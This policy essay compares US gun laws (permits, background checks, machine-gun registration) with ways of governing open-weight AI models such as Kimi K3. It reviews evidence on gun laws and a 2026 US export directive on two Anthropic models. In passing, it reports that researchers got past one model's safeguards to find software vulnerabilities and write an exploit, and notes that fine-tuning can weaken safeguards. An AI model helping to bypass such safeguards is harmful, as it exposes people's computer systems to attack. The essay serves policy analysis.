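# Lessons from firearms regulation for governing open-weight AI models

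## How guns and open-weight models reach private hands

Federal firearms law in the United States mainly regulates the businesses that make and sell guns, and places lighter duties on the people who own them afterwards. Governments now face a similar question about whom to regulate for open-weight AI models, which also leave their maker's control once they reach the public.

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets through training and that determine how the model responds to an input. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send in requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights are published as files that anyone can download, run and change. People often change a model by fine-tuning it, which is further training that can add abilities or weaken the developer's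 safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the line between open and closed is not sharp, because some developers release weights only on conditions. After an unrestricted release, no authority oversees what people do with the files.

US policy on open-weight models has so far been shaped by a comparison with telephone equipment. Seven senators cited the Chinese company Huawei when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models. Congress is paying billions of dollars to remove Huawei's equipment from American networks. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the legal scholar Sharma (2026) accepts the comparison as an account of how countries come to depend on a supplier, but she thinks it fails for the weights themselves because, unlike equipment, they can't be embargoed or removed. Firearms law offers a closer comparison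 because it has dealt for decades with a product that millions of private people already have.

### One handgun, from factory to second owner

The main federal law on the gun trade is the Gun Control Act of 1968, which Congress has amended several times. A company that makes pistols must hold a federal licence and put a serial number on each pistol's frame or receiver, the core part of a gun, which US law treats as a firearm in itself. The company records each pistol and ships it to a wholesaler or a shop. These businesses also need licences, because the Act generally forbids a licensed company to ship a gun across state lines to anyone without one. That rule ended the mail-order trade through which Lee Harvey Oswald had bought the rifle that killed President Kennedy.

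The shop is a licensed dealer and bears most of the Act's duties. Before handing over the pistol, the dealer must verify the buyer's identity, have the buyer complete and sign a federal form, and keep the form. The Act bars the dealer from selling a handgun to anyone under 21 or to a resident of another state. It also bars the dealer from selling any gun to someone the dealer knows or has reasonable cause to believe is in a prohibited class, such as people with a felony conviction. In 1968 the dealer had little besides the buyer's signed answers to judge whether the sale was legal. The Brady Act of 1993 added a check against government records, and the national computer system for it opened in 1998.

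The first buyer's main duty is to answer the form truthfully, including the question about who the gun is really for. After that, federal law requires very little of the owner of an ordinary pistol, with no registration or renewal.

Suppose the owner sells the pistol two years later to someone who answered an advertisement. A person who only occasionally sells guns from a personal collection needs no licence, and such a sale is called a private sale in US debate. Federal law bars the seller from selling to a resident of another state and, since a 1986 amendment, to anyone the seller knows or has reasonable cause to believe is in a prohibited class. But it doesn't require a background check, and the seller doesn't have to check the buyer's identification or keep a record. Some states add such requirements.

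Guns also reach private hands through theft. Knowingly possessing or selling a stolen gun is a federal crime. A 1994 federal law requires licensed dealers to report a theft from their stock within 48 hours of discovering it, but private owners have no such federal duty. Records are therefore fairly good from the factory to the first retail buyer, but they may stop there.

### One model, from Moonshot AI to everyone else

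Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On its Kimi blog, the company said that K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and conceded that its overall performance still trailed the strongest proprietary models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. For the first eleven days, K3 was a hosted model. People reached it through Moonshot's website, apps and API (the interface through which other software sends requests), so every request ran on computers that Moonshot or its suppliers controlled. Demand soon exceeded what those computers could handle. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days.

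On 27 July Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, a model hub (a website that hosts models for download). The files came to 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026). The licence on the model's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, gives "any person" the right, free of charge, to copy, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model. Its conditions are mostly commercial. A business that gives outsiders access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates together take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Users must obey applicable law, but the licence does not restrict who they can be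 or require them to record whom they pass the files to.

The model spread from the hub in several ways. Anyone with enough storage could keep a local copy. Hosting companies loaded the weights onto their own servers and sold access. On release day, Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), listed Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks among the foreign infrastructure companies that supported K3 that day, alongside Huawei and Alibaba Cloud in China. The coding companies Cursor and Cognition also put K3 into their products, so a programmer could use it without dealing with Moonshot.

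People then published derivatives, which are models made by changing or combining released ones. On 29 July the group Unsloth published compressed versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Even compressed, the model needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming computer has, according to Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF*. Another account on the hub, qtum, offers its own compressed set in *Kimi K3 GGUF*.

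Someone who sells a pistol no longer has it, but Moonshot still had K3 after publishing it, and so did the hub, the hosts and everyone who passed on a copy. The release even seems to have brought Moonshot more business, since its revenue from paid API access has reportedly tripled, according to Sharma.

### The two objects compared

The first difference between guns and weight files is that guns are much harder to copy. Making a second pistol takes metal, tools and labour, much as the first did, while copying K3 takes only disk space and a connection. At one gigabit per second, the full download takes about three and a half hours. Training the model is expensive, but only the developer pays for it. Running the largest models is also expensive, so a person can have a copy of K3 without owning hardware that can run it at a useful speed. Small models are much easier to run, and many work on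 an ordinary laptop.

Guns can in principle be recalled because each gun is a single object, and whoever gives it up no longer has it. Police can seize it, a government can buy it, and a manufacturer can ask for it back to repair a defect. A hosted model is even easier to recall, since the provider can switch it off for everyone. Once a model's weights have been downloaded, a hub can delete its page to stop further downloads from that page, but the copies on other people's disks remain. Sharma writes that a downloaded weight file "can be copied, run on your own machines, and kept forever".

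A pistol sold in 1968 will probably still fire today if its owners have looked after it, though it wears with use and needs ammunition. Model weights do not wear out, but users move on to newer models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that attention to a new open model on its hub lasts about six weeks on average. This matters more to a software company choosing its next model than to someone worried about misuse, because a model that can perform a harmful task in 2026 will still be able to perform it in 2036, probably on cheaper hardware. Unlike a stored gun, it may also have improved by then, through fine-tuning.

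It is hard to tell who has a gun or an open-weight model. Since 1986 Congress has forbidden the federal government to build a general registry of guns or gun owners, so researchers estimate ownership by surveying people. Still, a physical search can find a gun, and its serial number may lead back to a first sale. A weight file looks like any other large file, and its owner can encrypt it. A hub can log the downloads it serves, but not the copies people give each other on a drive. Large-scale use is easier to detect than possession, because companies that sell access to a model advertise it, and the machines that run the biggest models at speed are expensive and use a lot of power.

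Finally, guns and model weights cross borders differently. A gun has to be physically moved, so customs officers have a chance to stop it, and much of the Gun Control Act concerns movement between states. Kimi K3 went from a Beijing developer to an American hub, and to hosting companies on three continents, within a day. Weights published on an open hub are in effect available everywhere the hub is reachable. A government can act before release, and China's government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese laboratories' most advanced models. After release, each country has to deal with copies already inside its territory.

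### How many guns and how many models

About 76.2 million American adults owned a gun in December 2024, according to *Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026). Its national survey on privately made guns found that 28.6% of adults personally owned a working firearm, and the estimate applies that share to an adult population of 266.3 million. Nearly 13,000 people responded, 59% of those invited. The survey relied on self-reports, and some owners may not have wanted to disclose their guns, but the unit is clear, since the estimate counts adults who own at least one gun.

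No such figure exists for open-weight models. Counts of files and downloads are available, but they are very large and hard to interpret. Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an account of the hub's autumn report by Phoenix (凤凰网). Most of these are nearly unused. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a summary of the summer report by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters made up 83% of historical downloads, and those above 100 billion only 1%. Kimi K3 belongs to that last group, so it is a good example of how a frontier release spreads but is not typical of what people download.

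Lambert and Brand (2026) handle the long tail of models by focusing on roughly 1,500 mainline models from the larger developers, on which most of the others build. The most popular family is Alibaba's Qwen. In *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, Rai (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 show 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

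Estimates of how many derivatives Qwen has depend heavily on who is counting:

| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Qwen family | March | more than 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, every model tagged Qwen | March | more than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, summer report | August | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, company statement | August | more than 300,000 |
| Hugging Face, autumn report | November | more than 170,000 |

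The summer figure comes from Constellation Research's excerpt of the report, which also gives a growth rate of about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that pace, the count would rise from 151,448 to more than 170,000 by early November, so the hub's summer and autumn figures are consistent. Alibaba's total is nearly twice the hub's for the same month, presumably because Alibaba uses a wider definition.

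Download counts are a less reliable measure of how many people use models than derivative counts are of how many models exist. Automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, which inflates the counts, especially for small models, as Hugging Face acknowledges. Longpre and colleagues (2025) therefore used deduplicated internal records, which are more precise, in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Download counts can also understate use, because a hosting company may download a model once and then serve it to a million customers. Comparing 3 billion downloads with 76 million gun owners therefore does not show that users of open-weight models are forty times as common as gun owners.

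### How researchers evaluate gun laws

The value of a gun law as a lesson for AI depends partly on whether the law works for guns, which is hard to establish. Researchers cannot assign gun laws to states at random, so they have to compare states that passed a law with states that did not, even though the two groups already differed before the law passed.

The standard tool is difference-in-differences. The researcher measures the change in an outcome in the state that passed the law, measures the change over the same years in states that did not, and subtracts the second from the first:

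effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without the law)

Suppose gun homicides fall from 6.0 to 5.4 per 100,000 people in a state with a new law, while they rise from 5.0 to 5.2 in the comparison states. The estimated effect of the law is −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8, or 0.8 fewer deaths per 100,000. Subtracting one change from the other removes any fixed difference between the states and any national trend that affected them equally. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which nobody can verify directly. If the state also hired a thousand police officers that year, the estimate would include any effect they had on gun homicides.

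Synthetic control is useful when one state passes a law and no other state closely resembles it. Researchers compare that state with a weighted average of others, say 40% of one, 35% of another and 25% of a third, choosing the weights so that the average tracks the state's homicide rate in the years before the law. If the two rates diverge afterwards, the gap is the estimated effect of the law. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, researchers repeat the exercise for states that passed no law. If many of those states show gaps just as wide, the original gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

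The most thorough collection of such studies is *The Science of Gun Policy*, from the American research organisation RAND. Its fifth and last scheduled edition assesses 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition, according to RAND (2026). The reviewers rate the evidence separately for each pairing of a law with an outcome, so the same law can have one rating for suicide and another for homicide. In simplified form, the four ratings are these:

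- Inconclusive: studies of similar quality disagree, or the only study found an uncertain effect.
- Limited: at least one sound study found a statistically significant effect, even if others found nothing clear.
- Moderate: two or more studies found significant effects in the same direction, and no equally strong study contradicts them.
- Supportive: at least three studies point the same way, using at least two independent sets of data, or a rigorous experiment found the effect.

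A significant effect here is one that would turn up less than 5% of the time if the law did nothing. The ratings measure confidence that a law has an effect and in which direction. A law with supportive evidence may therefore still have a small effect, and an inconclusive rating does not mean that a law failed.

Many laws have stayed at the low end of this scale, mainly because data are scarce. There are only 50 states, and the outcomes of most interest are statistically rare. In a state of one million people with 40 gun homicides in a typical year, chance alone will move that number by about six from one year to the next. A law that prevented one homicide in ten would save four lives a year, a worthwhile effect but one that would be very hard to detect in the state's figures. *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* (2026), by Murphy and Morral of RAND, explains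 that with so little data, studies may miss real effects, and statistically significant results may exaggerate an effect or even get its direction wrong.

States also tend to pass related gun laws close together. If a state introduces a permit requirement and a storage law in the same session and homicides then fall, it is hard to tell how much each law contributed. State laws of the same name also differ in their details, so the number of states in a comparison depends on which laws the researcher counts as the same. The effects of a law may also spill over state borders. Murphy and Morral cite work by Morrison and colleagues that associated additional gun laws with fewer gun homicides both in the states that passed them and in neighbouring states. If the laws do have effects in neighbouring states, a study that uses those states as its comparison group will understate the laws' effects.

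Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by studying all of a state's gun laws at once, usually by counting them. One such study, by Tiderman and colleagues, found that having about 27 more laws was associated with a 24% lower rate of mass shootings. Murphy and Morral are wary of this approach. A count treats all laws as interchangeable, and it may partly measure a state's general willingness to regulate, which could go along with lower violence for reasons unrelated to any statute. Even taken at face value, a result for 27 laws together doesn't show a legislature which ones to copy.

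## Licences for gun buyers and for model users

Permit-to-purchase laws, which require people to get a government permit before buying a gun, are among the few gun controls that researchers have studied individually with fairly consistent results. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) found that restrictive gun laws in combination were associated with substantially fewer gun deaths, but its estimates for individual laws were often small and uncertain. Permits are also the gun control most similar to a licence for the users of an AI model, which the US government briefly required in June 2026.

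### How a buyer gets a permit

Missouri required permits for handguns until 2007. According to *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* (Bhatt, Wang and colleagues, 2020), buyers applied to the local sheriff with their name, age and reason for wanting the permit, and the sheriff's office checked the statements in the application. Applicants had to be at least 21 and could not have a conviction or pending charge for a crime that carried more than a year in prison, a dishonourable discharge from the military, a finding of mental incompetence or a past commitment to a mental health facility. The law also excluded fugitives and people known to be habitually drunk or drugged. Those who qualified received a permit they could take to any seller, whether a licensed dealer or a private owner.

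Other states require more. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of local, state and federal records, often with fingerprints, which make it hard to apply under someone else's name. The search takes time, so a new buyer has to wait. The state records matter because a check at the shop may cover only a federal database. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) points out that state databases are better for finding domestic violence misdemeanours, stalking offences and restraining orders. Applicants usually also have to appear in person at a police agency.

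A permit makes two kinds of illegal sale harder. A private seller who knows nothing about a buyer can ask to see the permit. A straw purchaser, who buys a gun for someone who couldn't pass a check, has to go to the police first and apply in their own name.

Doucette and colleagues counted eight states, plus the District of Columbia, with a permit law for handguns as of August 2024. Iowa repealed its law in 2021 and North Carolina did so in 2023. Michigan had dropped the requirement for purchases from dealers but restored it in 2024. Oregon voters approved a permit law in 2022, but legal challenges were still keeping it from taking effect two years later.

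### Permits compared with checks at the shop

A universal background check, which extends the buyer check to private sales, looks like a simpler way to get the same result. Siegel tested the two side by side, using homicide rates in 48 states from 1976 to 2022. New Hampshire and Vermont had too few deaths for usable figures. The method was difference-in-differences, in the form of a regression:

ln(homicide rate) = β₁ × (universal check only) + β₂ × (permit for all guns) + controls + state effect + year effect + error

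Each law variable is 1 when a state has the law and 0 when it doesn't, and Siegel counted a law from the second year after its enactment. The state effect accounts for fixed differences between states, and the year effect accounts for national trends. The controls include poverty, unemployment, imprisonment, alcohol consumption, other crime and three other gun laws. The outcome is the logarithm of the homicide rate, so a β₂ of −0.202 multiplies the rate by e^−0.202, or 0.817, a fall of 18.3%.

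| Outcome | Permit for all guns (95% interval) | Universal check only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm homicide | −18.3% (−32.0 to −1.9) | +3.7% (−5.3 to +13.6) |
| Other homicide | −4.5% (−14.4 to +6.6) | +2.9% (−2.6 to +8.8) |
| All homicide | −15.4% (−28.5 to −0.01) | +1.3% (−6.9 to +10.4) |

Firearm homicide was lower with permits, though the interval runs from almost no effect to a fall of nearly a third. It did not change significantly with universal checks alone. The row for other homicide tests the method, because if permits seemed to prevent stabbings as well as shootings, the likely explanation would be something else about the states that adopt them. Siegel found no significant change in killings without guns, which is reassuring, although that interval is wide enough to include a fall of a tenth.

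Siegel's permit group includes only the seven states that require a permit for every kind of gun. Siegel counts Maryland and New York, which license handgun buyers, as states with universal checks only. If handgun permits save lives, this classification should make universal checks look more effective than they are, yet the checks still show no benefit.

Siegel's results broadly agree with those of two earlier teams that made the same comparison. Crifasi and colleagues looked at urban counties up to 2015 and found firearm homicide 11% lower with permits and 10% higher with background checks alone. McCourt and colleagues found lower rates with permits in Connecticut and Missouri, but no association with universal background checks in Maryland or Pennsylvania.

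### Four states that changed their laws

Researchers can test permit laws more directly when a state adopts or repeals one. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies that used synthetic control to evaluate gun policies. Four of the studies concerned permits, and the reviewers called the evidence from them "compelling". Doucette and colleagues later applied a refined version of the method to hospital admissions for gun injuries from 2000 to 2016, adding Maryland and Michigan to the two states that the earlier work had covered.

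| Change in the law | Outcome | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts, 1995 | Firearm homicide, to 2005 | −40% | Degli Esposti and colleagues |
| Connecticut adopts, 1995 | Firearm homicide, to 2017 | −28% | Degli Esposti and colleagues |
| Missouri repeals, 2007 | Firearm homicide, to 2017 | +47% | Degli Esposti and colleagues |
| Missouri repeals, 2007 | Firearm suicide, ages 19 to 24 | +21.8% | Bhatt and colleagues |
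| Missouri repeals, 2007 | Firearm hospital admissions | +35.7% | Doucette and colleagues |
| Maryland adopts, 2013 | Firearm hospital admissions | −32.3% | Doucette and colleagues |
| Michigan repeals in part, 2012 | Firearm hospital admissions | −6.1%, not significant | Doucette and colleagues |

Violence fell in states that adopted permits and rose in Missouri after it abolished them. Michigan's repeal applied only to purchases from dealers, who still had to run the federal check, so it was a much smaller change than Missouri's and may have had little effect for that reason. The suicide result is less consistent than the table suggests, because Bhatt and colleagues found no rise in firearm suicide among Missourians aged 14 to 18, for whom they estimated a 5.2% fall.

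### Do permits cause the difference?

States with little gun violence may be more willing to pass permit laws. Because of this possible reverse causation, Siegel concludes that the study can't establish cause. The states that adopted permits had substantially lower firearm homicide before the laws passed. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between states, but not one that was already widening. Siegel reports that in half of the adopting states, the trend just before the law was moderately different from the trend elsewhere.

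Siegel replies that the method would show no change if homicide was falling before a law and kept falling at the same pace. That is true if every state shared the decline, but not if it was confined to the state that adopted the law. Suppose homicide in one state falls 2% a year faster than in the rest of the country for twenty years, and halfway through the state passes a permit law that has no effect. In a simple before-and-after comparison with the other states, the law would appear to have cut homicide by about 18%.

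The histories of Maryland and Missouri make reverse causation less likely. Maryland had more gun injuries than the average comparison state when it adopted its law, so it did not adopt the law because violence was already low. For reverse causation to explain Missouri as well, legislators would have to have abolished permits because violence was about to rise, which seems unlikely. However, Doucette and colleagues note that before the laws changed, gun admissions were already drifting slightly upwards in Missouri and slightly downwards in Maryland, relative to their comparison groups. Both drifts would exaggerate the estimated effect.

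Missouri also lowered the minimum age for a concealed carry permit from 23 to 21 in 2011 and to 19 in 2014, and in 2017 it let most adults carry a gun without a permit. An estimate that runs to 2017 may therefore include some of the effect of those changes.

The choice of comparison states makes a large difference to the size of the estimates. The hospital figures show how much:

| | Admissions per 100,000, before | After | Comparison average, before | After |
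|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 1.537 | 1.732 | 0.765 | 0.724 |
| Maryland | 1.719 | 1.044 | 0.938 | 0.923 |

With every comparison state weighted equally, the repeal in Missouri added 0.195 + 0.041 = 0.236 admissions per 100,000. Doucette and colleagues' weighted comparison puts the increase at 0.456. For Maryland, weighting reduces the estimated fall from 0.660 to 0.497. Weighting is justified because the average comparison state had only about half of Missouri's rate. But North Carolina has a weight of 0.74 in the Missouri comparison, so that result depends heavily on what happened there. Degli Esposti and colleagues also report that an unweighted comparison for Connecticut found a smaller fall in homicide than the 40% from synthetic control.

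Few states have changed their laws, so chance is hard to rule out. Doucette and colleagues repeated the Missouri analysis on each of its nine comparison states as if that state had repealed its law, and Missouri showed the largest increase. With ten states, however, Missouri would come first by luck one time in ten. Maryland's fall was the largest in a group of 39, which is stronger evidence, but it is based on only three years of data after the law. Few researchers have studied these laws, and one academic co-authored seven of the 17 studies in Degli Esposti and colleagues' review.

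RAND's final edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, from January 2026, reports "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce total and firearm homicides. The 2024 edition had already found limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings, according to The Trace (2024), a gun-violence news site. RAND's caution seems right because so many studies reuse the same few law changes. Permits probably reduce gun homicide, but nobody can say precisely by how much, and the 40% and 47% estimates are a poor guide to the effect in another state.

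### The stricter licence for machine guns

Federal law is much stricter for machine guns, which keep firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger back. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934 and later rules, a private buyer must apply to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives with fingerprints and a photograph, pass a background check and pay a $200 tax. The seller may hand over the gun only after the bureau approves. A national register lists each gun and its owner, and later sales between private people go through the same procedure. Possessing an unregistered machine gun is a felony with a maximum sentence of ten years.

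In 1986 Congress closed the register to new machine guns for private owners. The legal supply has been fixed since then, usually estimated at somewhat under 200,000, and a registered machine gun now typically costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Crimes with registered machine guns seem to be very rare, but national crime statistics don't record whether a gun was registered, so this impression rests on the few known cases. It is also hard to tell how much the licence contributes. People willing to pay as much for a gun as for a car, and to give the government their fingerprints, were probably never likely to commit armed robbery. Criminals who want automatic weapons use unregistered ones, which bypass licensing.

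The regime shows that a government can run a demanding licence for a long time if it covers a small class of weapons and leaves ordinary gun owners alone. A licence for AI could likewise apply only to the most capable models. The fixed supply of registered machine guns would be much harder to imitate, because anyone who has a model's weights can quickly make many working copies.

### Vetted access and gated downloads

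The direct counterpart of a permit-to-purchase law is a licence for the person who uses a model, though a government could also require the developer to get permission before releasing it. Developers already run private versions of user licensing. The most advanced is vetted access to a hosted model, where the provider decides who may send requests.

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered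 no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind and had let only a handful of organisations use it.

In some respects vetted access is a stronger control than a gun permit. Police who issue a permit rarely see what the owner does with the gun. Anthropic can monitor how people use a hosted model, and it requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It can also withdraw access immediately, without retrieving anything. But the company chooses whom to trust, whereas the grounds for refusing a gun permit are set by statute.

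Gated downloads are the equivalent of buyer licensing for model weights. The developer places the files on a model hub but requires each person to log in, give a name and affiliation, accept the terms of use and sometimes wait for approval. Often the only check is a form that the applicant fills in, as in gun sales before the Brady Act. The main weakness, which a stricter check wouldn't fix, is that the developer loses control of the files after the first download. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly.

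Governments could make such gates compulsory. An essay in Just Security considers export controls on open models, which would force developers to verify their users' identities, as banks must do with their customers. The essay argues that this would destroy the core of open access and probably hurt American innovation without effectively reducing foreign risks. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse at home. The first objection describes the drawbacks fairly, though a government might accept them if it thought a particular model dangerous enough. The objection about domestic misuse is more serious, because it concerns whether licensing would screen for the right people.

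### The directive of 12 June 2026

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department required a licence to export either model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that the requirement covers exports to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. It includes people inside the country because, under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the United States had applied export controls to chips but never before to an AI model.

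The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser say up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, though some of them will have become US citizens.

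The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its statement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The restrictions ended in two steps. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it blocked more harmless programming requests too. Access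 returned on 1 July.

Under a permit-to-purchase law, a gun buyer applies in advance, and the police have time to identify the buyer and search the records. The directive left out almost all of these steps, and Anthropic would have had to sort its entire customer base by nationality in an evening. So the shutdown doesn't show that user licences are unworkable for hosted models. The list of approved organisations was ready within two weeks, and companies may be better prepared next time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for assessing users' nationality.

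Nationality was a strange criterion for requiring a licence. Gun permit laws mostly exclude people because of something in their record, such as a violent offence or a restraining order. Nationality is a very poor predictor of whether someone will attack a hospital's computers, and an American criminal would have needed no licence.

The directive also controlled access to an ability that people could get elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models.

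Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the next day's release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a market response to the directive. Training a large model takes much longer than a day, so the directive affected at most the timing and advertising of the release. They offer stronger evidence in their figures on the wider market, where Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, up from less than 2% of all traffic in late 2024. Many customers who lost Fable 5 would have had a substitute available, even if it was weaker.

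### Licences after unlicensed copies exist

Gun permits can be useful even when unlicensed guns are available. The United States already had tens of millions of gun owners when Maryland adopted its law, and hospital admissions for gun injuries still seem to have fallen. A person who is refused a permit has to find someone willing to sell them a gun anyway, which is risky for both. In a survey of people with experience of Baltimore's underground gun market, which Doucette and colleagues cite, 40% said that guns had become harder to find after the 2013 law. The other respondents did not report more difficulty, so the law seems to have made illegal guns harder for some people to get without cutting off the supply.

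Model weights differ from guns because one leak can supply everyone. Suppose each licence holder has a one in a thousand chance of passing on their gun or their copy of the weights. Among 1,000 gun owners, about one gun is passed on and the other 999 stay with police-vetted owners. Among 1,000 people with a copy of a model's weights, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 10,000 holders, it is about one in 22,000. Licensing downloads could therefore work for a while for weights shared with twenty carefully chosen laboratories, but it could hardly work for a public release.

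Once a model's weights are public, a licence mainly binds people who want to obey it. Companies, universities and public agencies would probably comply because they have auditors and contracts to worry about. Their compliance would have some value, since many accidents happen inside well-meaning organisations, but it would not prevent the deliberate misuse that most licensing proposals are meant to stop. A licence could also reach people who depend on a hosting company because the model is too large for their own machines. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still work after release only at chokepoints, meaning stages of supply that few actors control and users cannot easily avoid. Kimi K3 has hosts on several continents, so users could fairly easily avoid a licence required in one country, and small models need no host at all.

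A user licence can bind everyone who uses a hosted model whose weights nobody has published. Its effect depends on how much more the licensed model can do than the best open-weight model. If Mythos 5 can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can, vetting its users keeps most people from using that ability until an open-weight model can match it. If Anthropic's tests are right, there was no such gap for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

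A government could go further and make it a crime to possess certain weights without a licence, as it is with machine guns. Police would seldom find the files by looking for them, so the offence would mostly give prosecutors an extra charge against people whose computers police had already seized for another reason.

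## Background checks at sale and checks by model distributors

A background check requires the seller to have the buyer's record searched before handing over the gun, whereas a licence requires the buyer to go to an authority before the purchase. A similar rule for open-weight models would place the duty on the businesses that distribute them, such as model hubs and hosting companies, so a government would not have to license millions of users. Federal background checks on gun buyers began in 1994, so researchers have had time to study whom they stop.

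### From the form to the answer

The buyer first completes Form 4473, giving identifying details and answering questions about convictions and other disqualifying facts. The dealer then sends the buyer's details to the national background check system, NICS. In most states the FBI runs the search, and elsewhere a state agency does some or all of it. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), the search covers two national crime databases and NICS's own index. If the search finds a record, staff check whether it belongs to the buyer and whether it is disqualifying. If both are true, they deny the sale.

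Most gun buyers get the result of their background check while they are still in the shop. *Fast Facts* (2021), from the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, reports that about 89% of checks in 2019 gave an immediate answer. The rest are delayed, often because a record is incomplete, such as an arrest with no outcome entered.

If the FBI delays a check and has not denied the sale by the end of the third business day, federal law lets the dealer go ahead. ATF, the federal bureau that polices the gun trade, gives the example of a check that starts on a Thursday. The three days are Friday, Monday and Tuesday, so the dealer may hand over the gun on Wednesday morning. Some states require a longer wait. The man who murdered nine people in a Charleston church in 2015 had bought his pistol after a delay of this kind.

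The rule matters because buyers whose checks are delayed are more likely than others to be prohibited from having a gun. NBC News' *The FBI didn't finish over 1 million gun background checks in time* counted 1,002,274 checks in 2020 and 2021 that took longer than three business days, or 4.2% of the total. The FBI eventually finished about a quarter of them and found 11,564 people who had already got a gun they were not allowed to have. That is roughly 4.6% of the finished checks, about three times the FBI's usual denial rate. Nobody knows how many prohibited buyers were in the checks it never finished.

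NSSF opposes a longer wait. It argues that police traces do not show that guns sold after a delay are more likely than others to reach criminals. It also says that only 0.7% of delayed checks in 2019 were never resolved. NBC's figures imply a far higher share for the next two years, and the surge in sales during the pandemic is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

When the FBI denies a sale after the dealer was already allowed to complete it, the FBI asks the dealer whether the buyer has taken the gun. If so, it tells ATF, which may try to get the gun back. The FBI referred 3,139 possible cases to ATF in 2023.

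### How many people the check stops

*Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 22.4 million applications for gun transfers and permits in 2021. Checking agencies denied about 371,000 of them, or 1.7%. Between 1994 and 2021, they denied nearly 4.8 million out of 314 million. Of the 2021 denials for which agencies gave a reason, 46% were for felony convictions, charges or arrests.

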